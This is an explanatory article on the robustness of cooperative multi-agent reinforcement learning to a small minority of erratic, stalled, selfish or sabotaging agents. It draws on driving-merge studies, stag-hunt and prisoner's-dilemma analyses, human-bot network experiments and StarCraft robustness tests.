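# Robustness of cooperative AI to a small minority of erratic agents

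## What does it mean for a cooperative agent to withstand a few erratic partners?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn by trial and error to act well together in a shared environment. Engineers have tried it on path planning, self-driving cars and voltage control in power networks. According to *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), most of this work assumes a closed environment, where the important features stay the same after training. Those features include the other agents. A learner usually trains with partners that behave in an orderly, repeatable way, and then has to work with partners that may not. A difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use is called a distribution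 shift. This section concerns a small shift, in which most partners behave as before and a few make mistakes, break down or act independently of the team.

### A merge where one driver does not yield

In a zipper merge, cars in two lanes have to cross over within a short stretch of road. If each driver lets one car in and then goes, traffic flows. A driver who has only known such traffic can start moving into a gap before it is wide enough, because the car behind has always made room. This habit becomes dangerous when the car behind doesn't make room.

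Tang (2020), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, simulated a merge of this kind using the geometry of a real road. Up to about ten other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following the car ahead, with an added rule for safe lane changes. Tang trained one car in this traffic, with a reward of 100 for reaching its destination and a penalty that rose to 500 for a collision. It succeeded in 95% of 250 trials among the rule-based cars. When Tang replaced half of those cars with cars that had also learned to drive by reward, success fell to 77% and collisions rose from 4% to 12%. Tang explains that a learner exploits whatever its training traffic allows, so if the other cars always yield, it can earn more reward by driving very aggressively. However, the replacements made up half the traffic rather than a small minority, and they were competent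 drivers with different habits. The experiment therefore shows how the failure can arise, but not how large it would be with one bad driver in fifty.

An agent that treats every partner as uncooperative can still fail. In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) gave each simulated driver on a main road a cooperation level between 0 (ignores the merging car) and 1 (slows down if the merging car looks likely to arrive first). They then tested several planners, which are programs that simulate the next few seconds before each move. The planner that treated every driver as willing to yield merged fastest. The one that treated every driver as unwilling was slowest and most often reached the 50-second time limit. Both crashed in well over 1% of runs, while a planner given each driver's true level had no crashes in 1,000 runs.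 The levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so this study also tests mixed traffic rather than a rare uncooperative driver.

### How cooperative agents learn

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes. After each step the environment returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total. In a cooperative team, all members often receive the same reward. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) explain in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this shared reward pushes the agents towards the common objective but makes it hard to work out whose action earned it. An erratic teammate makes this even harder, because its mistakes also lower the reward of agents that acted correctly.

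In self-play, the other agents in training are copies or earlier versions of the learner. The method needs no outside partners, but the agents sometimes adapt too closely to one another. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard MARL algorithms tend to settle on arbitrary conventions that work inside the training group and fail with outsiders. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the others follow it too, like driving on the right. To detect the problem, researchers repeat the training from different random starts, pair agents from separate runs ("cross-play"), and compare the scores with those from self-play. A large gap means that the agents rely on conventions specific to their own run. A small gap suggests only that they can coordinate with unfamiliar partners that behave in an orderly way,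 and an erratic partner may follow no convention at all.

The main alternative is to train with a wider partner population, the set of policies that a learner meets during training. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual form, in which the learner maximises its expected reward averaged equally over all partners. If one partner in a population of fifty is erratic but could bring in as much reward as any other, a learner that fails with it completely loses only about 2% of its training score, so there is little pressure to learn anything about that partner.

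### Kinds of erratic agent

Some agents follow the convention but occasionally slip. In game theory, the economist Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand" describes such slips. As Econlib explains it, each player allows for a small probability that somebody makes a mistake, and an equilibrium is "trembling-hand perfect" if it still holds. MARL researchers simulate these mistakes by overwriting actions. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, swaps each cooperative agent's chosen action for a random permitted one with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. At probability 1, the agent always acts at random, and its partners can learn from watching it only that its next move is unpredictable.

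Unlike an erratic agent, one that has stopped working is predictable once the others have noticed it. When a car stalls in the lane, for example, most of the danger is in the first few seconds. A selfish agent, such as a driver who never yields because it saves time, can also be predictable to anyone who knows what it wants.

Computer network engineers have long distinguished selfish machines from faulty ones. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) examines computers with different owners that store backups for one another. It divides them into altruistic machines, which follow the protocol regardless; rational ones, which depart from it when they benefit; and Byzantine ones, which may depart from it in any way and for any reason. Penalties can deter selfish machines but don't help with broken ones. A designer may also reasonably assume that only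 a few machines are broken at once, whereas all of them may have a motive to cheat. The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 2019), a reprint of a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger while traitors among them try to confuse the rest. The term covers both breakdown and malice, which need to be kept separate here.

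An agent is "erratic" here if the other agents cannot predict its actions from the shared conventions, whatever the cause. This includes the slipping, random, stalled and selfish agents. The separate term "saboteur" refers to an agent that chooses its actions to lower the others' results. Unlike a saboteur, a random agent sometimes does the right thing by luck, and it does not time its wrong moves to do the most harm.

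Saboteurs remain useful as a worst case, for a reason that Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) give in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. Once training has ended and the team's policies are fixed, the team is simply part of the attacker's environment. Finding the most harmful behaviour is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and a most harmful policy exists. On average, the team will score at least as well with a random or stalled agent in the same seat as it does against that policy. However, experimenters can only test against the best attacker that training found, so the measured minimum score may be too high. A team that collapses under sabotage may also still do well with a teammate that only makes mistakes. This matters when reading the literature because, as Gross and colleagues point out, existing tests of cooperative MARL have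 concentrated on hostile interference.

How the disturbance is spread across agents also matters. Ten agents that each act at random a tenth of the time produce, on average, as many random actions as one agent that always acts at random while nine behave perfectly. In the first case every agent is mostly reliable, whereas in the second the others could in principle identify the random agent and avoid depending on it. In a large experimental study, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that robustness to small disturbances of every agent was a poor predictor of robustness to a larger disturbance of one agent.

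### Robustness, resilience and how to measure them

Robustness is how much performance a team keeps during a disturbance, and resilience is how well its performance recovers afterward. A power grid that holds its voltage through small fluctuations in demand is robust, and one that recovers quickly after an earthquake is resilient. A team can have one without the other. For example, a team of robots may work tolerably well with a faulty member but never regain its formation after the fault clears.

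The simplest measure of robustness is how much a team's score drops when some of its agents are erratic, compared with when none are. Setting a threshold for the drop gives a failure rate. Gross and colleagues, for example, count an episode as a failure if its reward falls more than two standard deviations below the policy's usual mean. They add that a low reward does not by itself reveal a coordination failure, in which the agents' choices clash, because one agent may just have played badly. If one member of a team of ten stops working and the other nine carry on as before, the score can be expected to fall by around a tenth. Cooperation has collapsed only if the nine also stop working well with one another.

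Part of any loss may be unavoidable. Even a skilled driver cannot get quickly past a stalled lorry on a single-lane road. Some tasks also need several cooperators at once, like the simulated merge in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022), where one cooperative car alone cannot open the gap. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) compares an agent's score with that of an approximately best response to the same partner. ("ZSC" stands for zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a partner at first meeting, without further training.) The difference between the two scores estimates how much of the loss a better policy could have avoided.

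Researchers also have to choose how to combine results over partners. An agent that scores 100 with forty-nine partners and 0 with the fiftieth has an average of 98 but a worst-partner score of 0. Teiletche and colleagues report worst-partner scores for four games. In a rendezvous game and a cooking game, agents that had trained with self-play partners scored zero with their least compatible partner in all five training runs. The method Teiletche and colleagues propose averaged 31.2 on this measure in the cooking game, but with a standard deviation of 44.6 across runs, so its score also varied greatly by chance between runs. Worst-partner scores are unstable in general because each rests on a single pairing, and they also depend on which partners are in the test set.

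Resilience has to be measured over time. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) tracks a team's welfare with and without a disturbance and divides one curve by the other, first for the decline and then for the recovery. A ratio of 1 means that the disturbance made no difference. The test was a game in which agents pick apples from trees that die if stripped bare. Two bots that over-harvest joined the group and left after 25, 50 or 75 steps. Resilience was lower the longer the bots stayed. Agents trained by reinforcement learning kept eating at the same rate after the bots left, while agents that ran on the language model GPT-4 seemed to adjust and had higher resilience scores. However, each curve averages only five episodes, and the ranking was generally reversed when apples vanished without any bots.

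### Why a small share matters

Suppose that 2% of drivers are erratic. Any one driver is unlikely to be erratic, but a car that meets 30 drivers, drawn independently, has a 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, chance of meeting at least one who is. With 100 drivers, the chance rises to 87%.

A car's risk of crashing into an erratic driver depends on the share of drivers who are erratic and on how well the car's policy handles them. If 2% of drivers are erratic and one in ten meetings with them ends in a crash, the risk over 30 drivers is 1 − 0.998^30, or about 6%. If the policy fails in only one such meeting in a thousand, the risk drops to about 0.06%.

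The calculation assumes that each driver is erratic independently of the others, but erratic behaviour often comes in clusters, as when fog descends or many cars run the same faulty software. Clustering doesn't change the average number of erratic drivers met per journey, but more journeys involve none, and the rest tend to involve several at once. Clustering may well be the more realistic assumption for artificial agents that share a single policy.

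### The ideal experiment

An experimenter has to vary the erratic share separately in training and in testing to learn whether orderly training makes agents fragile and whether disorderly training helps. The experimenter could train policies in groups with, say, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20% erratic agents, for equal numbers of steps and from several random starts, and then test every policy at every share, for 36 combinations in all. Results for the policies trained at 0% show how quickly performance falls as the erratic share rises. Testing all the policies at 0% shows how much disorderly training lowers performance when no agents are erratic. The remaining combinations show whether the training share has to match the share encountered in use, or whether a policy trained at 10% also does well at 2%.

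Tang's merging study contains a partial grid of this type, although it varies how many cars are rule-based and not how many are erratic. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Traffic in training | Tested: all rule-based | Tested: 50% rule-based | Tested: 30% rule-based | Tested: 10% rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rule-based | 94.8 | 77.2 | – | – |
| 30% rule-based | 96.0 | 91.2 | 95.2 | – |
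| 10% rule-based | 93.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 98.2 |

Mixed training removed most of the drop from 95% to 77%. It did not clearly reduce performance in the original traffic, where the three policies' results were within about two standard errors of one another. But the later policies had also trained for longer, because each stage built on the one before, so variety may not account for all of the improvement.

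Training with noise does not always help an agent perform under the same noise, so the missing combinations need to be tested. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) tested single agents that build up a store of skills from experience. Under one type of noise, agents that had learned with that noise scored 70.00, and agents that had learned without it scored 78.75. This result may not apply to teams, because a noisy partner is different from noise in the material that one agent learns from. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a small comparison of this kind in a card game, with noise in the agents' beliefs about the cards during training only, testing only, or both.

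The erratic agents used in testing should also be new to the cooperative agent, because otherwise a good score may only reflect familiarity with particular agents. When erratic agents are rare, testing also requires many trials. With ten other cars on the road and 2% of drivers erratic, only about 18% of episodes contain an erratic driver, so a test of 250 episodes yields about 46 that show how the agent handles one. Averaging these with the other 204 can make even a serious weakness look like ordinary variation, which is a good reason to report the two groups separately.

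## Why can a few erratic agents undo cooperation among many?

A few erratic agents can reduce a team's output by far more than their own share of the work. This happens when the other agents change their behaviour in response, or when they carry on as before and their usual behaviour no longer works. Cooperation may become too risky to be worthwhile, one mistake may set off a long series of retaliations, and agents that trained with orderly partners may never have learned to manage without them.

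### Thresholds

In the stag hunt, a standard game about trust, each hunter chooses between hunting a stag, which takes everyone's help, and catching a rabbit alone. Suppose that a share of the stag is worth 4 points, a rabbit is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag gets 0 if their partner fails to help. Let p be the probability that the partner is erratic and fails to help. Hunting the stag earns 4(1 − p) points on average, which is at least 3 as long as p is at most 25%.

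With ten hunters who must all help, each one depends on nine others. If each of these fails independently with probability p, the chance that all nine help is (1 − p)^9, and hunting the stag is worthwhile only if 4(1 − p)^9 is at least 3. The limit on p falls to about 3.1%. At 5%, all nine help in only 63% of hunts, so hunting the stag yields about 2.5 points on average, less than the 3 points from catching rabbits.

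The limit is much higher if the team can spare a member. The table gives the highest p at which cooperation still pays, for the same 4, 3 and 0 points:

| Hunters in the team | All must help | One may fail to help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | – |
| 5 | 6.9% | 24% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Some tasks have no threshold. If ten robots search a field and one wanders at random, the other nine still cover their own parts, and their work is as useful as before. The same share of erratic agents can therefore be harmless in one task and ruinous in another, so it is risky to generalise from a single test environment.

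How erratic the agent is also matters. Suppose one member of the team of ten chooses between stag and rabbit by tossing a coin, and the others reliably hunt stag. The stag hunt then succeeds half the time and yields 2 points on average, so the other nine should hunt rabbit instead. If that member chooses rabbit in only one hunt out of ten, hunting stag yields 3.6 points on average, and the others should keep doing it.

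The hunters' scores don't show where cooperation ends. In the team of ten, the average score falls smoothly from 4 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 3.1%. Above 3.1%, every reliable hunter catches rabbits and the score stays at 3. A researcher who records only the scores will see a 25% drop that levels off, even though cooperation has gone from complete to nonexistent.

Doubts about the other reliable hunters can end cooperation with even fewer erratic hunters. When 2% of hunters are erratic, hunting the stag yields an expected 3.3 points, and everyone should hunt it. But if each hunter also thinks there is a 2% chance that any given reliable hunter will lose confidence and stay away, the expected value drops to 2.8. Each hunter should then stay away, which makes the doubt self-fulfilling.

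Training with erratic partners can therefore teach a learner not to cooperate. A learner that trains in groups of ten with an erratic share of 5% will earn more by catching rabbits, so a good learning algorithm will teach it to do that. It may then keep catching rabbits even in a group with no erratic agents. A risk-averse learner would give up on the stag at an even lower erratic share.

### How one slip echoes

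A lot of cooperation consists of repeated exchanges, in which each side can respond to what the other did last time. The usual model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points in any single round, but a player who will meet the same partner again may do better by cooperating.

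A player using tit-for-tat, a simple rule for this game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat won a computer tournament that Robert Axelrod held in 1980 among 14 strategies from leading game theorists (Neill, 2001, *Optimality Under Noise*). Two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating as long as neither makes a mistake.

If player A defects once by accident, B copies the defection in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. The round after, A copies B's defection and B goes back to cooperating. From then on the two take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

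A second slip can end the alternation in two ways. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both return to cooperation. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another slip restarts the alternation. When both kinds of slip are equally likely, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in full cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection over the long run. Each player cooperates half the time and averages 2.25 points per round.

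This result holds however rare the slips are. Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, derives a formula for players who react only to their partner's last move. Let a be the probability that a player cooperates after the partner cooperated, and f the probability that it cooperates after the partner defected. Two such players settle at a cooperation level of f/(1 − a + f). For tit-for-tat with a small slip rate e, a is 1 − e and f is e, so the level is e/(2e), or one half. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had already shown that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. According to Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Molander's analysis shows that two tit-for-tat players earn exactly the same long-run payoff as two players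 who move at random.

This long-run result can take many rounds to appear, though. If each player slips once in 1,000 moves, a pair that meets for 50 rounds has a 90% chance of making no slips. The result matters most for agents that deal with each other thousands of times, as software agents often do.

Errors that only turn cooperation into defection do more damage than errors that go both ways. A machine that has run out of battery, for example, can fail to help but is unlikely to help by accident. Sigmund shows that if only cooperation can fail, two tit-for-tat players end up defecting in every round, because neither ever cooperates by mistake and so restores cooperation. Neill notes that when the players move in turn instead of simultaneously, a single accidental defection takes two tit-for-tat players straight into continuous mutual defection.

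Between two players, the damage stays within the pair. It can spread in a larger group when agents see only how the whole group is doing and so can't direct their response at the agent responsible. Suppose that each agent contributes to a common pot whatever the average member contributed in the previous round, except for one agent that always contributes nothing. In a group of ten, the others' contributions shrink by a tenth each round and halve in about seven rounds. In a group of fifty, halving takes about 34 rounds. Contributions from the others approach zero in both groups, and the share of erratic agents affects only how fast. If the erratic agent contributes random amounts instead, the others drift towards its average, which may be fairly high.

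### Forgiveness and contrition

Players can end a cycle of retaliation by forgiving some defections. Under a rule called generous tit-for-tat, a player always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with probability f. If f is too high, the partner can profit by defecting on purpose.

A partner who defects once against a generous player and then cooperates again earns 5 points for the defection. In the next round, the player either forgives, with probability f, which gives the partner 3 points, or retaliates, which gives the partner 0. The partner averages 5 + 3f points over the two rounds, compared with 6 for cooperating twice, so a single defection gains nothing as long as f is at most one third. A partner who defects in every round averages 5f + 1(1 − f), or 1 + 4f, points per round, which exceeds the 3 points for cooperation only if f is above one half. The stricter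 limit applies, so the player can forgive up to one defection in three without making defection worthwhile.

The university lecture *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* gives a general formula for the same limit in terms of the payoffs. The limit is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), where R is each player's payoff when both cooperate, P is each player's payoff when both defect, T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the payoff for cooperating against a defector.

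Forgiving a third of defections restores most of the cooperation lost to mistakes. If players defect by mistake in 1% of their responses to cooperation, Sigmund's formula gives a cooperation level of 97% with this much forgiveness, compared with 50% for plain tit-for-tat.

How much forgiveness is safe depends on how much cooperation is worth. In one of Sigmund's examples, a player can pay 5 dollars to give another player 15, and the limit on forgiveness is the net gain divided by the benefit, or two thirds. If the other player received only 6 dollars, the limit would be one sixth. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports a similar pattern for players who take turns: forgiveness is essential when there is noise, but others can exploit it when cooperation isn't valuable enough, and it also fails in a population that exploiters already dominate.

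In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population in which successful rules become more common, to see which rules would spread. Grim repeated the simulation with 121 rules, all slightly unreliable. Rules close to constant defection spread first, but by the 250th generation tit-for-tat had effectively eliminated them. It was then replaced by rules that forgave about 10%, then 20% and finally 30% of defections, the last being the available rule closest to one third. When Grim put the players on a grid where each met only its neighbours, the best rule seemed to be one that forgave two thirds. The strict rule was useful while defectors were common, but the generous ones did better once most players were cooperating and most defections were mistakes, as in a team where a small minority of agents slip.

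Even when players forgive one third of defections, a single slip still leads to two retaliations on average. A contrite player avoids most of these by accepting punishment for its own mistakes. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes a version in which each player has a good or bad standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. Under the rule, called contrite tit-for-tat, a player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. If A defects by accident, B retaliates once without losing its standing, A cooperates during the retaliation, and both then resume cooperation.

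Another rule, Pavlov, is to cooperate only if both players made the same move in the previous round. After a slip both players defect once and then cooperate. The table shows the moves from the round in which A slips, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

| Rule that both players follow | A's moves | B's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D C D C D C | C D C D C D |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | D C C C C C | C D C C C C |
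| Pavlov | D D C C C C | C D C C C C |

Contrition works when a player makes the wrong move, because both players can see what happened. It can fail when a player misperceives a move, which matters for machines with imperfect sensors. If B wrongly believes that A defected, B retaliates, thinking this is justified, and A sees an unprovoked defection. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that the two then take turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players do. They also describe a modified Pavlov rule that withstands both kinds of error.

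The best remedy for noise also depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis. Generosity was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, while contrition restored cooperation even faster when they had. An agent in a mixed group can't assume that its partners restore cooperation the same way it does, so generosity may be the safer choice.

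All of these remedies are for partners that usually respond sensibly, but a partner that chooses by coin toss every round doesn't respond to anything. Against it, a player earns 3 points a round by always defecting, 2.25 with tit-for-tat and only 2 by forgiving a third of defections. Forgiveness suits nine partners who occasionally slip, but it does slightly worse than tit-for-tat against one who is always random. An agent has to tell the two kinds of partner apart to do well with both.

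### Learned reliance

The players in these games follow fixed rules or weigh known risks. An agent that learns by reward may instead fail because its training rewarded carelessness.

Suppose a merging car saves 5 points of reward by squeezing into a small gap and loses 500 in a collision. If the car behind always yields, the learner will learn to squeeze in every time. If 2% of drivers don't yield and each of these encounters ends in a collision, collisions lose it an average of 10 points per attempt, and it should wait for a larger gap. If only 0.1% don't yield, the average loss is half a point, so squeezing in is again the better choice and erratic drivers are too rare to change the policy. Designers can change this balance by raising the collision penalty or making erratic drivers more common.

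Lack of experience with erratic partners makes the problem worse. Reinforcement learning improves a policy using the situations that agents reach during training. If every partner is orderly, the learner may never find itself halfway into a gap that is closing. Its neural network will still produce an action there, but training has not corrected that action, so it may be sensible only by luck.

One erratic agent could temporarily make several competent ones erratic. After responding badly to it, a learner is in a situation even further from its training, and its own behaviour starts to look strange to the agents around it. If they trained in the same orderly group, they also have little experience with strange behaviour, and their responses may surprise others in turn. How far this spreads depends on whether the task gives agents time to recover, as driving with long distances between cars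 does and carrying a load together does not.

Agents in self-play do encounter some erratic behavior. At the start of training they all act more or less at random, but they are still too unskilled to make good use of the experience, and later training can overwrite what they learned. Many algorithms also keep some randomness in the agents' choices so that they continue to try new actions. These random choices usually become rarer as the policies improve, and they are mostly brief slips, which give little practice with a partner that stays erratic for a whole episode.

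In tests, reliance and a threshold produce different behavior. Hunters who doubt their partners turn to the safe option, while agents that have learned to rely on others keep trying to cooperate and fail because the help doesn't come. Tang's merging car, which collided three times as often when half the traffic changed its habits, is an example of the second pattern. A reliant agent needs practice with erratic partners, but the same practice may only confirm to a cautious agent that cooperation is too risky.

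### When noise helps a group

A few erratic agents can also improve coordination. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people online for a colouring game and ran 230 sessions, each on a network of 20 positions. Each player chose one of three colours and could change it at any time. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours. They had five minutes to find a solution and earned more for finding it faster.

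In 180 of the sessions, three simple programs, or bots, replaced human players without the others' knowledge. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, or kept its current colour if that was already the least common. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers placed the bots at the best-connected positions, at the least connected ones or at random.

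All-human groups solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots with 10% noise held the best-connected positions, groups solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of noise and position differed significantly from the all-human games. With nine comparisons, the one significant result's p-value of 0.015 is not small enough to rule out chance. However, an overall test also found that the conditions differed, and the noisy bots helped most in networks with few possible solutions, which fits Shirado and Christakis's explanation.

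The explanation is that groups can get stuck when every player already has the colour least common among its neighbours, but two neighbours somewhere still clash. No player can then reduce the number of clashes alone, so reaching a solution requires someone to increase it temporarily. Bots without noise never did this. They reduced the number of clashes, but those that no single player could resolve lasted longer. Bots with 30% noise shortened these deadlocks but caused more clashes overall. Only bots with 10% noise both reduced clashes and shortened deadlocks. They also made people in central positions more willing to try an apparently wrong colour, and made those at the edges steadier. The gains reached links between people who had no contact with a bot.

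A random pick among three colours is sensible a third of the time, so a bot with 10% noise made an odd choice in only about 7% of its decisions, or once every 22 seconds, and otherwise played competently. An odd choice did little harm, because the neighbours could respond within seconds and the bot would usually correct it at its next move. In a merge, the bot may not get another move to correct its mistake. The economist Simon Gächter compares the colouring game to the stag hunt, where hunters have a reason to go after the rabbit alone. Both games involve a conflict between local and group success, but in the ten-person hunt above, one odd choice is enough to lose the stag.

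The more random the bots were, the less satisfied their human neighbours were with them, even though the group as a whole benefited. In a further experiment with 340 people, Shirado and Christakis told the players which positions were bots, and the solution times did not differ significantly from those of groups that had not been told.

In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) studied noise in what people know rather than in what they do. They gave groups with shared goals noisy local information about which action was correct. Groups agreed on the right action less often in larger networks with fewer local connections and unevenly distributed information, where small pockets of people held on to wrong beliefs. Participants who actively explored alternatives did better. This is consistent with the colouring experiment, where some willingness to depart from the locally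 obvious choice also helped groups that would otherwise have been stuck.

A few bots can also influence a group by deciding who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots intervened in the connections between people playing a game in which they could contribute to a common good. Cooperation rose from 60% to 79%, and even a single bot could raise it. These bots were purposeful rather than erratic, but their success shows how much a small minority can do by changing a group's structure. An erratic agent that broke useful connections at random might reduce cooperation by as much.

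In a more recent experiment, people were much less sensitive to one odd member than the averaging rule described earlier suggests. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, placed one bot in each group with three people. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Players saw the group's total but not what each member gave. The bot either gave everything, gave nothing or matched the previous average.

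Contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and ended at around 30 to 40 whichever bot was present. If the three people had copied the group's average exactly, a bot that gave nothing would have reduced their contributions to about 8% of the starting level by the tenth round. Mutzner and colleagues attribute the smaller decline to people's tendency to stick with their own earlier choices as well as respond to the group. There were fewer than 30 groups per type of bot, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect, but it would have been hard to miss a collapse. The bot that gave nothing was perfectly consistent, so it was more like a selfish partner than a random one.

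## How far do trained teams fall when one member misbehaves?

Engineers usually stop updating a team's policies after training, so the agents can respond to a misbehaving teammate only in ways they have already learned. To test how well they cope, researchers train a team normally and then corrupt what one agent observes or does. Most teams in these tests perform much worse, often even when the bad actions are random. But the teams are usually small, so one agent makes up a large share of the team.

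### Early tests in StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of tests for cooperative MARL, consists of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side has its own policy and sees only its surroundings, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) trained a team for a battle with five units on each side, then corrupted the observations of one unit. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate from 98.9% to zero.

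For the attack, Lin and colleagues first trained a saboteur policy to find which of this unit's actions would hurt the team most. They then searched for small changes to the unit's observations that would make its own policy choose those actions. The unit observed 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes added up to about 8.3 on average.

In a separate test, they controlled the unit's actions directly, which allows a comparison between random behaviour and sabotage. Each result comes from 500 games:

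| How the unit chose its actions | Average reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action its own network rated worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| As a trained saboteur | 9.39 | 0% |

In this battle, a unit acting at random was almost as harmful as the trained saboteur, causing about 84% as much loss of reward. The team with the random unit won almost no games but kept more than half its reward, because units earn reward for damaging the enemy even when they lose.

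The saboteur did not act randomly, however. It hid until its team was almost beaten, then moved towards the enemy, sometimes luring teammates along. The unit that took its worst-rated actions walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a larger team copes better. They trained one unit as a "traitor" in the same five-unit battle and in a battle between two groups of eleven marines. In each battle they tested two teams, one trained with QMIX and one with MAPPO, both common algorithms. Without a traitor, all four teams won at least 97% of their games. With a traitor, three teams won none of their 32 games and the fourth won two. Increasing the team from five to eleven gave almost no protection, although the traitor's share of the team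 fell from 20% to 9%.

A saboteur can also do harm by misleading its teammates. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) rewarded a saboteur for steering its teammates towards harmful actions. A second learning program chose those actions by trial and error. The saboteur could alter what the others observed only by moving and acting in the game. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, its teammates, which were all working normally, split into two groups, reached the enemy at different times and scattered their fire instead of concentrating it on one enemy at a time.

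The same method had much less effect on ten real robots that had learned to gather in one place. The saboteur drew one robot away, and the others gathered as usual. Saboteurs trained with four earlier methods moved away alone, without misleading any other robots. Since even these trained saboteurs failed, a robot moving at random would probably not have misled the group either. The task is also easy to complete when one robot misbehaves, because the other nine can gather without it.

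### A missing fighter or failed cooperation?

A team of five with one useless member has to fight five enemies with four units. It might lose even if those four cooperate perfectly.

A simple model of combat by the engineer Frederick Lanchester gives a rough idea of how much one missing fighter matters. In this model, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies and their effectiveness. The team wins if k times the square of its number exceeds the square of the enemy's number, where k is the effectiveness of one of the team's units relative to one enemy unit. Four units can therefore beat five if k is above about 1.6, and ten can beat eleven if k is above about 1.2.

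The casualties that Guo and colleagues report make it possible to estimate k. In the model, k times the square of the team's number, minus the square of the enemy's number, stays constant throughout a battle. The eleven marines trained with QMIX normally beat eleven enemies with nine marines left, so k × 121 − 121 = k × 81, and k is about 3. The table gives estimates for all four teams, treating the traitor as absent:

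| Team | k without a traitor | k needed to win one unit short | k with a traitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units, QMIX | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 units, MAPPO | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 11 units, QMIX | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 11 units, MAPPO | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

If the remaining units had stayed as effective as usual, they would have won comfortably. Instead, they fought no better than the game's built-in program, and sometimes worse. The model leaves out differences between unit types, and an effective team may need all its members to hold a formation. But losing one fighter does not seem enough to explain these defeats, so cooperation among the remaining units probably broke down as well. The same reasoning applies to the study by Lin and colleagues, in which a team with one random unit fought the same five-unit battle and had also trained with QMIX.

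Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, disabled one or two randomly chosen units, without making any unit hostile or random. The win rates of most teams dropped sharply, but a team trained specifically for breakdowns in coordination still won 88% of its battles with one of its eight marines disabled. A better policy could therefore have won many of the battles that ordinary teams lost. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of practice with partial failures of coordination.

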